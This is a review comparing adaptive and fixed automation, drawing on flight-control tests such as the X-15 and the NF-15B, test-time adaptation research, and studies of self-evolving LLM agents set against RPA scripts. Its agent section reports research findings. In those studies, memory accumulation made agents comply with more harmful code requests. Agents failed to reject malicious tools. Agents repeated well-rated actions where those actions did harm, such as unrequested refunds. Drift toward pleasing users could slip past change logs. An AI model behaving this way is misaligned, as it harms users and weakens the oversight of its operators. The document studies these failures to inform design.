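Itoh and Inagaki (2014) tested a situation in which operator control is a poor remedy. Skilled drivers in a moving simulator began to steer towards a vehicle that was passing them. One version of the system sounded an alert, another stiffened the steering wheel to discourage the manoeuvre, and a third took over the steering and kept the car in a safe position. The takeover was the most effective, and the other two were about equally effective. Drivers found all three acceptable but rated the takeover lowest.

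O'Hara and Higgins point out that the experiment did not compare these systems with fixed automation, so it cannot show that adapting was better than a system that always steered. It does show that the version people like best may not be the safest. The driver's mistake was the trigger, so a system that asked for consent would be asking someone who had just failed to see the other vehicle, and the answer might come after the collision.

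Miller's levels of authority, described earlier, include one between consent and forced takeover, in which the automation acts unless the supervisor steps in. Miller suggests the automation could first wait for an agreed period. He also warns that the supervisor may not be able to step in fast enough, and that stepping in could make the system unstable. For example, a driver who wrenches the wheel against an automatic swerve might cause a worse accident than either the driver or the automation would have caused alone.

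### Miller's case against complete transparency

The panel in the Army experiment showed one estimate and two thresholds, but not how the automation tuned the radio or chose which pump to open. Rated workload did not rise with this modest amount of information. That result does not contradict Miller's argument that automation saves no mental work if people have to follow everything it does, because the panel was far from complete. The added mental work Miller describes must either begin when operators are shown more than this or be too small to detect with 24 pilots.

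Ruff and Calhoun provide better evidence that checking automation takes up operators' time. In an early experiment on planning drone routes, people took longer when the automation did more of the work, because they spent the time checking an imperfect aid's suggestions. A display of the aid's reasoning might have made each check quicker, but operators would still have had to read it.

Miller's remedy is delegation through the playbook system described earlier, in which the operator and the software work from a shared model of the tasks. If the operator orders an attack on an airfield, the model already includes flying in, attacking and flying out, so the operator starts with a good idea of what will happen. The software needs to report mainly when it cannot follow the plan, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, or because a failure or a headwind has made success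 unlikely.

When operators cannot plan ahead in such detail, Miller lets them state priorities instead. In a system for allocating radio bandwidth on a battlefield, a commander might give requests for weather information a value of 0.2, but 0.8 if they belong to a reconnaissance mission and concern a particular satellite and division. The software applies the most specific rule that fits. This covers requests that nobody foresaw, but is less predictable than a plan. A commander with dozens of overlapping rules, which may also have to be combined with those of senior officers, might struggle to predict which request will get through.

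The Army results support part of Miller's argument. Comprehension was highest, at 0.85, when pilots had the opaque display and approved the changes themselves. They knew which tasks were automated without an explanation because they had made the decisions, and adding the panel did not improve this score. However, pilots answered questions about the future better when they had the panel, so a display could give them information that approving the changes did not.

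Tests of delegation are less conclusive. When Miller described the playbook, he had not yet tested it rigorously with operators, and he noted that delegating to a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can cause more work than it saves. In 2010 Shaw and colleagues had students control three drones under three conditions: manual control only, a choice between manual control and automated scripts, or those two options plus almost complete autonomy. O'Hara and Higgins report that the students tracked targets best when they had the most options. But that condition also offered the most automation, which may explain the better tracking.

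When an unexpected event occurred, the students raised the automation on the parts of the job that the event had not affected and did the affected parts themselves. This was sensible, whereas a trigger that measured only workload might have automated the task that the automation could not handle. But students dealt with these events about equally well in all three versions, so their approach had no measurable advantage.

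Ruff and Calhoun describe later prototypes that let a drone operator move between flying by hand, sketching a path and ordering a whole play by voice. Nineteen drone operators rated the idea promising, although a later trial with pilots and gamers showed that the interface needed to be more flexible and easier to use. In a smaller experiment, people could usually sketch a complicated flight path in under a minute. The researchers estimated that this would take 90 per cent less attention than flying the path by hand, but they compared sketching with a calculated flying time and left out any time spent watching the aircraft afterwards.

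Flexible delegation also has the drawback that operators must remember the level of automation they chose for each task. In another of the laboratory's experiments, operators assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They performed better when the two steps had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. With mixed levels, they sometimes acted on a mistaken belief about which level was in use. The researchers had set these levels, and operators who set their own may remember them better. But an operator who adjusts the automation of every task separately will create many such mixtures.

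### Removing the cost or moving it

Kidwell's experiment fits the trade-off between competency, workload and unpredictability, because operators who took charge had fewer surprises but more work. The Army experiment suggests that this trade-off can be reduced. The pilots who approved each change knew much more about what the automation had been doing, and they did not rate their workload as higher. With a sample of 24, a small increase could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a large one.

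The difference probably lies in how much of the decision the operator has to make. Kidwell's students had to notice that they needed help, choose a level and select it during the mission. The Army pilots only had to look at a coloured switch and accept or ignore the suggestion. When the machine detects the need for a change and the person consents to it, the person gets most of the knowledge that comes from being in charge, with much less effort. This depends on suggestions being good and fairly rare. If a system requests approval too often, operators may start approving everything without thinking, and they may then know no more than if the system had made the changes without asking.

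A display can save the operator work, such as guessing when a task will come back, but it adds work if it shows things the operator does not need. Johnson found that, on average across many experiments, trust was healthier when changes followed the operator's state or an event and the system made them transparent. This result fits the Army averages better than the Army report's advice. But trust is not the same as understanding, and none of these experiments directly measured how well operators could predict the automation's next change.

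Both remedies also work best for handoffs, where a whole task moves and a person can accept or refuse it. A flight controller that retunes itself may change its settings many times a minute, too often for a pilot to approve each change. A display of the settings would be of little use to a pilot who cannot tell how a new value will change the aircraft's response.

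## Flight tests of controllers that adjust themselves

Control engineers have three ways to deal with an aircraft whose response to the controls changes in flight. A robust controller keeps a single setting that works acceptably over a stated range of change. A scheduled controller looks up its setting in a table, using measured conditions such as airspeed and altitude. An adaptive controller changes its setting according to the error, which is the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended motion.

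Suppose a rudder has twice as much effect at high speed as at low speed. A robust controller would use a compromise setting that is slightly too weak at low speed and slightly too strong at high speed, while a scheduled controller would halve its commands at high speed. An adaptive controller can also correct for a damaged rudder, but the scheduled one would not, because its table of settings doesn't cover damage.

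Robust and scheduled controllers are both fixed automation. Anyone with a scheduled controller's table and an airspeed indicator can work out which setting it is using. An adaptive controller's setting also depends on past errors, which a pilot cannot look up. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky combine the two methods in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, adding an adaptive part to a scheduled controller to deal with the uncertainty the schedule leaves.

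Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the 1984 crash of a B-1A bomber as an example of brittleness. The bomber's wings changed their angle of sweep without a matching transfer of fuel, which made the aircraft less stable than its control system could tolerate.

### How a controller learns and how it drifts

NASA tested adaptive controllers on a modified F-15 fighter from 2006. They added corrections to the ordinary commands, and each correction was an input multiplied by an adjustable weight. With the signs arranged so that a positive error means too little response, the learning rule was roughly:

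change in w = G × (e × x − L × |e| × w) × Δt

Here w is the weight, x is the input, e is the error and G sets the speed of learning. L pulls the weight back towards zero, and Δt is the time step, which was 0.0125 seconds on the F-15.

Suppose a pilot asks for a roll of 10 degrees per second, but damage has halved the effect of the controls, so the aircraft rolls at only 5. The controller multiplies the pilot's command by 1 + w, where w starts at 0. If G is 0.08 and L is 0, the first step raises w by 0.08 × 5 × 10 × 0.0125 = 0.05. The controller now commands 10.5, and the aircraft rolls at 5.25. If the aircraft responded instantly, w would reach about 0.98 within a second, and the aircraft would roll at about 9.9 degrees per second.

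The rule needs no information about the damage because it adjusts w in response to any error, but this means it also responds to errors that damage didn't cause. On the F-15, signals took four or five time steps to pass between the learning software and the flight computer. Suppose the aircraft in the example is undamaged but its response arrives four steps late. The error is 10 during those steps, so w rises to 0.4 and the controller commands 14 when 10 would be enough. If the pilot holds the stick still, the aircraft rolls too fast and the rule brings w back down, but if the pilot keeps reversing the stick, each reversal pushes w up again.

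Noise can do more lasting harm if it enters both the error e and the input x. Suppose x is set equal to the error, and a sensor always reads 1 degree per second too high or too low. The product e × x is then 1 either way, so the weight grows by 0.08 a second even in straight and level flight. After 12.5 seconds, the controller's corrections are twice as large as at the start. Engineers call this growth parameter drift. If x were unrelated to the noise, the positive and negative products would mostly cancel.

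The controller NASA flew in 2006 had a fault of this kind. According to *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, one of its inputs came from the same error that drove the learning, so the weight tended to grow in one direction. Together with the delay, this could start an oscillation that increased the error and made the weight grow faster, even after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

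Designers restrain drift with the L term, limits on the weights, and a dead zone, which stops learning while errors are small. NASA set the F-15's dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors that a healthy aircraft produced in a simulator.

### The X-15 across its flight range

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for tail surfaces to work, so the pilot steered with small thrusters. Starting in 1961, one of the three X-15s made 65 flights with an adaptive controller, while the other two used fixed settings. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the results.

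The adaptive controller compared the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot had asked for, and multiplied the difference by a number called the gain to set how far the tail moved. It raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered it if the oscillation grew. The gain was therefore high in thin air, where the tail had little effect, and low in thick air, even though the controller didn't measure speed or altitude.

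Over most of a flight, pilots rated the aircraft with adaptive control about the same as the one with fixed settings. The adaptive one was better at high altitude and on re-entry, because its high gain stopped the aircraft swaying before the air thickened. With fixed settings, the swaying often lasted until the forces on the aircraft were rising quickly, when a badly timed correction from the pilot could make the swaying worse.

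One X-15 pilot called the adaptive aircraft vastly superior in those phases, but also credited an autopilot that held the aircraft's attitude, a better control stick, and a single set of controls for tail and thrusters. An aircraft with a fixed controller could have had all of these, so adaptation accounts for only part of the advantage.

NASA also used a simulator to make the X-15 so unstable that nobody could fly it unaided, but its handling was still acceptable with the adaptive controller. This suggests a wide range of reliable operation. However, the adaptive controller was compared with having no stabilising system, and a good fixed controller might have coped with some of the same changes.

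The X-15's adaptive controller hid cues that pilots normally get from an aircraft's motion. An aircraft normally tips slightly when its landing gear comes down, and its nose drops as it slows, but the X-15 with this controller did neither. Thompson and Welsh wrote in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that it felt solid until the pilot lost control. They attributed the missing cues to rate command, in which the stick sets how fast the aircraft rotates, and not to adaptation. A fixed controller with rate command would hide the same cues.

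Adaptation hid failures because when one of the controller's two channels failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. NASA counted ten electronic failures in the 65 flights. Pilots noticed one, and maintenance technicians later found eight that had not affected performance. The compensation made the aircraft more reliable, but its pilots did not know that they had lost a backup.

### The fatal flight of November 1967

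Major Michael Adams took off on 15 November 1967 to fly the X-15 to 250,000 feet. About a minute after the aircraft's release, electrical noise began to disturb its systems. NASA (2015) traced the noise to an experiment in a wing pod, where a motor sparked in the thin air. The same equipment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble.

The controller lowered its gain in response to the noise, as it would for an oscillation. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the lower gain would have mattered little in thick air, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the thrusters switched on automatically when the average gain passed 90 per cent and off when it fell below 60 per cent. The noise therefore kept them off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no light or message to show that they were off.

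Adams eventually switched to a separate manual thruster control, but apparently misread an instrument and steered the X-15 off its heading. The aircraft was flying sideways at 240,000 feet when it entered a spin. NASA's later review found that engineers had modified a critical flight instrument for an experiment and that the instrument did not show which mode it was in. Ground staff also failed to tell Adams about faults because they assumed he knew more than they did.

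In the spin, the gain went wrong in the opposite direction and rose to its maximum, because large commands and fast rotation masked the small oscillations that normally brought it down. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thicker air, where that gain was far too high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could move. They controlled roll as well as pitch, so Adams lost control of both. He could have lowered the gain by hand, but he had no indication that it was the problem and was under violent acceleration. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet, and he was killed.

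Thompson and Welsh blamed the accident only partly on adaptation, since separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or tail surfaces that moved faster, would have prevented the final oscillation. They still faulted the controller because it was meant to work despite such limits. They advised designers to consider a few fixed or scheduled gains first, noting that the X-15s with fixed gains had handled satisfactorily beyond six times the speed of sound.

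The crash is weak evidence about failure rates. The X-15s made nearly 200 flights with one fatal accident, and the adaptive aircraft made about a third of those flights. Even if the type of controller made no difference, the accident had about a one in three chance of happening to that aircraft. The sequence of events is stronger evidence for the critics, because the hidden gain was wrong for the conditions twice and Adams could not see it either time.

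In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* and argued that a modern adaptive controller would have prevented it. They represented the electrical fault as one tail surface losing 80 per cent of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive with the old controller, but completed the flight with theirs, which is mathematically guaranteed to be stable under stated assumptions. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers.

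That conclusion goes too far, because Dydek and colleagues simulated a tail surface that had lost most of its effect, while Thompson and Welsh described noise that lowered the gain and disabled the thrusters. The simulation had no thrusters, and it used a simple control program in place of the pilot, so it could not include a misread instrument. It also failed to reproduce the recovery from the spin. It does suggest that modern adaptive controllers can handle a sudden loss of control power that the X-15's controller could not have handled.

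### Simulated damage on the F-15

NASA simulated two kinds of damage on the F-15. In one, software moved the canards, a pair of small wings near the nose, in a way that made the aircraft less stable. A more negative canard setting means worse simulated damage. Bosworth measured the phase margin, which is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that a control loop can take before it becomes unstable.

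| Canard setting | Phase margin without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

This is some of the best evidence for the defenders' claim because the two versions were compared under the same conditions as the damage became steadily worse. Adaptation did not change the margin when the damage was mild, but nearly tripled it when the damage was severe.

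However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the −1.50 setting, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed commands more closely, but it had less margin against fast oscillations and could eventually have made its structure vibrate. The controller adjusted the weights to reduce the error and did not measure how much margin was left.

In slides that accompany the paper by Burken and colleagues, a pilot calls the aircraft with the canard failure "much more predictable" when adaptation is on. The pilot was predicting the aircraft's response to the stick, which adaptation made more regular. Engineers trying to predict the controller's weights had a harder task than they would have had with a fixed controller.

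The second kind of damage was a frozen left tail surface. Pulling the stick back then produced half the usual pitch and an even larger unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, had two pilots fly in close formation with another aircraft and rate the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for precise tracking. With the tail frozen at three different angles, the ratings for the same task were:

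| Angle from normal position | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two flights in which the controller did not adapt. Both pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, apparently without realising it. Bosworth noted in slides on the tests that this diagonal movement made the controller's task harder, because the pitch and roll commands now rose and fell together. The pilot and the controller were adjusting to each other as well as to the fault.

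With adaptation on, Pilot A said at one point that the aircraft felt undamaged again, and measured unwanted roll was about 30 per cent lower. Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and increase the motion they are meant to stop. The three frozen positions should have felt almost the same in gentle manoeuvres, so the difference between ratings of 7 and 4 probably came from what the controller had learned on each flight.

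Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll measurements into the pitch control. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching but also distorted the roll. Increasing a second weight would have restored the normal roll response, according to their model of the aircraft. The controller never made that change, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

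### Simpler controllers and the F/A-18

Burken and colleagues then redesigned the controller. They removed the inputs calculated from the error and replaced the many dead zones with one per axis. The separate dead zones had let designers tune the learning for each input, but this proved complicated and not worth the effort. They also slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres and made unused weights shrink over time.

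With the tail frozen at its normal position, average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without adaptation, 5 with the 2006 controller and 3 with the redesigned one. In a separate test of rolling from side to side, the largest roll error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the redesigned controller, while the 2006 controller did no better than no adaptation.

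The ratings came from few flights, and a difference of one point could easily be due to a pilot's mood or practice. The smaller roll error is more convincing. Neither result isolates the effect of simplicity, because the redesign removed some complications and added others. The tests show that two adaptive controllers can differ more from each other than an adaptive controller differs from a fixed one.

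NASA also flew adaptive controllers on a full-size F/A-18. Less, a NASA test pilot, said the aim was to improve safety after structural damage or control surface failure. In 2013, NASA used an F/A-18 to test a deliberately simple design for the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and a small adaptive part strengthens its response when the rocket strays too far from its course and weakens it when unwanted vibrations appear. The aircraft imitated the rocket's slow pitching on more than 100 simulated ascents, some normal and some extreme.

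NASA's engineers chose this design because it was predictable and they could relate it to ordinary stability margins. They acknowledged that if they had known exactly how the rocket and the weather would behave, they could have tuned a fixed controller before launch and left out the adaptive part. The flights gave them confidence in the software, but NASA's account does not compare the adaptive controller's failure rate with that of a fixed controller.

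### What flight adds, and what limits on adaptation cost

Flight tests expose a controller to conditions that its designers did not think to include in laboratory tests. The X-15's controller had already flown on an F-101 fighter, but the X-15's control linkages had more slack, so the pilot's stick shook when engineers connected the controller to a full-size ground simulator. The electrical noise that began the accident appeared only at high altitude. On the F-15, dead zones that suited an undamaged aircraft in a simulator blocked useful learning in a damaged one. The pilots also changed how they flew as they gained experience.

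Flight tests are poor at measuring rare failures. Even after 65 flights without an accident, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate was below about 4.6 per cent. The F-15's pilots also knew they were testing simulated damage, whereas a pilot whose aircraft is really damaged may not know what has broken.

Limits make an adaptive controller easier to predict, but they reduce the damage it can handle. In the earlier example, a limit of 0.5 on w would keep the controller from commanding more than 1.5 times what the pilot asked for, and engineers could test both ends of that range before flight. But with the controls at half strength, the aircraft would roll at only 7.5 degrees per second when the pilot asked for 10. When the F-15's tail was frozen, a pitch weight often reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a higher limit might have allowed better control.

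A gain limit also has to be safe in every condition where the controller might reach it. The X-15's minimum gain gave acceptable handling in the atmosphere but left the thrusters off above the atmosphere. Its maximum gain worked in thin air but caused the final oscillation in thicker air. Lowering the maximum as the air thickened might have prevented that oscillation, but the controller would have needed the speed and altitude measurements that adaptation was meant to make unnecessary.

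## Tests of AI that keeps learning and of agents against fixed scripts

The F-15's adaptive controller could measure its errors by comparing the pilot's command with sensor readings of what the aircraft did. An AI model that labels photographs usually gets no such feedback after release. If fog blurs a camera's pictures, for example, nobody supplies the right labels for them. Test-time adaptation methods adjust a model to new data without any correct labels.

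### Learning without the answers

A widely used method called Tent adjusts the model so that it becomes more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each label. If a model gives a picture a 60 per cent chance of showing a cat and a 40 per cent chance of showing a dog, H is 0.97 bits. At 90 and 10 per cent, H is 0.47 bits. After each batch of pictures, Tent adjusts a small set of the model's weights to lower H.

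This can work because fog affects all pictures in similar ways. If most of the model's top labels are right, a change that strengthens them also tends to help with harder pictures. But if the picture in the example shows a dog, the change strengthens the wrong label. The model is then more likely to call the next foggy dog a cat, and that mistake pushes the weights further in the same direction. Nothing in the method stops this, since a model that labels every picture "cat" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

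Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, found that earlier tests had been too short to reveal the problem. They built streams of 7.5 million pictures, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of distortion slowly replaced another. They balanced the distortions to keep a model that never adapted about equally accurate throughout, so any steady decline had to come from the adaptation. They counted a method as "collapsed" if it became less accurate than the unadapted model. The table shows the percentage of pictures each method labelled correctly.

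| Method | Usual test | Longer test, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Rescaling each batch only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA is a version of Tent that ignores uncertain or repetitive predictions. It did very well on the usual test but was almost useless by the end of the longer one. RDumb uses the same kind of learning rule as ETA but restores the original model after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 pictures. EATA instead penalises large changes from the original weights. This kept it from falling below the unadapted model with the network in the table, but not with another type of network.

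The rescaling method adapts by adjusting each batch using only that batch's average and spread. Unlike Tent, whose behaviour depends on every picture it has processed so far, it carries nothing over to the next batch, so its errors cannot build up.

Limited adaptation more than doubled accuracy in bad conditions, but accuracy fell almost to zero when adaptation was unrestricted. Even 38.9 per cent accuracy is far too low to count as reliable, so the test shows a higher average but not a wider range of reliable operation.

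### Keeping the model near its starting point

Another common safeguard uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, supplies provisional labels, and the other, the student, learns from them. After each update, the software moves the teacher slightly towards the student:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual β of 0.999, a single bad update hardly affects the teacher. But after n updates, the original model's direct share in the average is βⁿ, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes. Those mistakes make its labels worse, and the students trained on them get worse too.

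Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a teacher that never changes (β = 1). With one simple learning rule, the averaging teacher was 27.3 per cent accurate on a standard test and the frozen teacher 28.8 per cent. When the researchers repeated the same pictures 20 times, the averaging teacher's accuracy fell to 7.9 per cent, below the unadapted model's 18.0, while that of the frozen teacher, whose mistakes do not grow, rose to 31.3.

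They then tried four published methods on five long tests with two batch sizes, which makes 40 combinations. The original methods ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 of them, and the versions with a frozen teacher did so in three of them.

A frozen teacher also limits useful learning. One method, CoTTA, scored 52.8 per cent on a long test with its averaging teacher and 35.4 per cent with a frozen one. But the better score may not last. The number of pictures that the original model got right and the adapted one got wrong kept rising, and over 100 repetitions, CoTTA with a slowly averaging teacher fell well below the frozen version. A company that tried such a system for a month might see the gains and miss the later decline.

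RDumb, which resets the model on a schedule, performed well against the newer methods in the comparison by Sójka and colleagues. It had the best average accuracy with large batches, at 53.3 per cent, and was within three percentage points of the best with small ones. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) argues that scheduled resets happen regardless of whether the model is close to collapse, and discard knowledge that could be useful later. Its method resets only parts of the model, and only when the model is at risk of collapse. The paper reports better results, particularly in difficult conditions.

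A selective reset needs a trigger that depends on the state of the model. With RDumb, an operator always knows that the model is at most 1,000 updates away from a version that engineers have tested. Selective resets may be more accurate, but they don't provide that guarantee.

### Prediction models in hospitals

Hospitals usually learn later what happened to each patient, which gives them an advantage over a camera in fog. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 20 per cent risk of dying, and better care then halves that risk. If the model stays fixed, its estimate is now twice the true risk. Staff can correct this by halving its estimates for that group, which keeps the patients within the group in the same order and is easy to explain to doctors. Retraining the whole model might fit the new data better, but it could also change which patients trigger a warning.

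A model can also learn the wrong risk from outcomes that its own warnings have changed. For example, 40 out of 100 patients with a certain symptom might deteriorate without treatment, but only 10 if the model warns the doctors and they treat everyone. If engineers retrain the model on these outcomes without recording the treatment, it will estimate the risk at 10 per cent. If the hospital issues warnings only above 20 per cent, the next 100 patients will get no warning, and 40 will deteriorate. Retraining on those outcomes will push the estimate back above 20 per cent, and the warnings will resume.

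A fixed model would have kept warning about this symptom. In the earlier case, where care improved for everyone, the fixed model went wrong. A hospital therefore has to know why outcomes changed before choosing between a fixed model and one that keeps learning. Recording treatments helps, but estimating the risk without treatment also requires data on similar patients who were not treated.

### Agents that change their own memory and tools

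An AI agent can change its behaviour while its underlying model stays the same, for example by saving notes on finished tasks and consulting them later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied four ways agents change themselves: retraining the model, adding to memory, making or finding tools, and rearranging the steps of their work.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved strategies that had worked. After that, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In another experiment, agents looked for new tools on the internet and failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time. An agent with a fixed set of tools would not face that risk.

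An agent that remembers past ratings can also learn to repeat a well-rated action where it does harm. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in which some action had earned good ratings, each followed by a new request for which that action was inappropriate. One customer service agent began offering refunds that nobody had asked for. A medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60 per cent of cases. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so this figure does not measure how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, although they saw similar results with simulated users.

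Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ruled out one simple explanation, which is that longer instructions distract a model from its safety training. They compared agents with notes from harmless tasks against agents that had no notes but received extra instructions of the same length. The percentages of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out were:

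| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The effect therefore came from the content of the notes, which described how to complete tasks but never when to decline one. GPT-4o became less safe as it consulted more notes, and none of the seven models in the wider study returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience. Adding notes about refusing harmful requests helped, but the agents then also refused harmless ones.

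These results support the critics, even though the notes were plain text that an operator could have read in full. Each note was harmless, and someone who read them all would have known exactly what had changed in the agent but might still not have predicted that it would refuse less often.

Self-changing agents get better at the tasks they practise. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in simulated markets based partly on real prices. The researchers compared nine ways of using past experience with a baseline that kept nothing between tasks. Each agent had five chances to learn before being tested on tasks it had not seen.

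On similar tasks, seven of the nine methods beat the baseline. When the researchers changed how the market data looked or who the other traders were, only four did. The advantage shrank as conditions moved away from those the agents had met, which is the opposite of what defenders of adaptive automation would hope for. However, the agents could have learned from further experience in the changed market, which the test did not allow.

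Lin and colleagues examined this in another test, where a pattern held for three tasks and then changed for the next two. After one task under the new pattern, three methods had improved more than the baseline, and after two tasks, seven had. The researchers considered none of them reliable. The method with the largest gain after two tasks did worst on similar tasks in the earlier test, perhaps because an agent that quickly replaces an old rule will also replace a good one after a single misleading case.

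After learning three unrelated tasks, agents using eight of the nine methods lost less of their earlier ability than the baseline did. Losses were concentrated in a minority of runs, so they are easy to miss in an average.

A log of changes might not reveal a gradual decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a test can record every update and still miss drift if the standard for choosing updates has also changed. For instance, an agent that judges its own notes by user ratings might slowly start to prefer notes that please users over notes that are correct. Each log entry would still show an improvement by the standard in use at the time.

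### Agents and scripts on the same tasks

Comparing agents with scripts tests adaptive against fixed automation more directly, because both can do the same office work. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared them on three exercises from a website for people who build scripts. The scripts ran in UiPath, a commercial tool, and the agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with software that let it see and control a screen.

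| Task | Script: successes and average time | Agent: successes and average time | Set-up time, script | Set-up time, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10, 140 s | 0 of 1 | 40 min | – |
| Report when a share price falls below $70 | 10 of 10, 54 s | 9 of 10, 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Copy details from four invoices | 10 of 10, 20 s | 6 of 10, 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

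The scripts were faster and never failed. With only ten runs each, the difference in success on the invoices could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The agent's clear advantage was in set-up time, although about two of the four hours spent on the invoice script went on learning a text-recognition tool and correcting a mistake in the output format. For a job done twice a year, an agent that takes 15 minutes to instruct may be a better choice than a more reliable script that takes longer to write.

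The script coped with every layout of the changing form, a task that should have favoured the agent. Its developer knew in advance that the boxes would move, and a script can find a box by its label as easily as by its position. Like the steam-engine governor, such a script varies its response without being adaptive. The agent also found the right boxes each time the layout changed, but the software around it froze before the agent finished the task.

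Průcha and colleagues found some of the agent's errors difficult to diagnose and had no easy way to make its choices less random. For example, it sometimes opened a spreadsheet program it did not need, which usually ruined the run. The model dates from May 2025 and the screen-control software was a trial version, so the success rates are weak evidence of how agents perform in late 2026.

In a newer comparison from a real workplace, *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built a script and an agent to collect breast scan reports from a Brazilian laboratory's website for a doctor who had been downloading them by hand. Both worked through the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. Each had to decide which documents to download and avoid similar-looking letters used to prepare for surgery.

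| Measure | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions out of 456 | 5 | 16 |
| Reports missed out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The published percentages imply that the agent made 12 wrong decisions in the first round and 4 in the second, while the script made 3 and 2. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the two were equally reliable at completing the work, because both obtained every report for every registered patient. This cannot be true of the agent's first round, which accounts for all five of the reports it missed.

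The script's wrong decisions were also easier to correct than the agent's. The researchers traced the script's mistakes to a rule that sometimes picked the wrong part of a web page, and the mistakes stopped when they fixed it. They could not explain why the agent did better in the second week with the same patients and instructions. This is some of the clearest evidence that fixed automation is easier to understand and correct, though it comes from one pair of programs.

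The study is weak evidence about how well agents can perform. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model from 2025, and a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes at a higher price. The website also did not change during the study, so the study did not test the agent's main advantage.

Neither comparison tested a change that the script's developer had not expected. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest substitute. It tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one made up of questions that require browsing the web and using files, and the other a simulation of airline customer service. In some runs, the researchers renamed parts of the agents' tools, reordered fields and changed date formats. In others, they made the tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time. Most models did nearly as well as before in both cases.

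Renaming a field can stop a simple script, so the result supports the claim that agents keep working where scripts break. But the researchers ran no scripts for comparison, and they caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

Designers can combine scripts and agents. Many established platforms for building scripts now let a user insert a step that calls an AI agent, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). A script might collect and file incoming emails, for example, while an agent drafts the replies. The Brazilian agent also worked alongside ordinary code, which filtered the reports by date and keyword and downloaded them. The agent only had to navigate the website, so an agent doing the whole job might make more mistakes.

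### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

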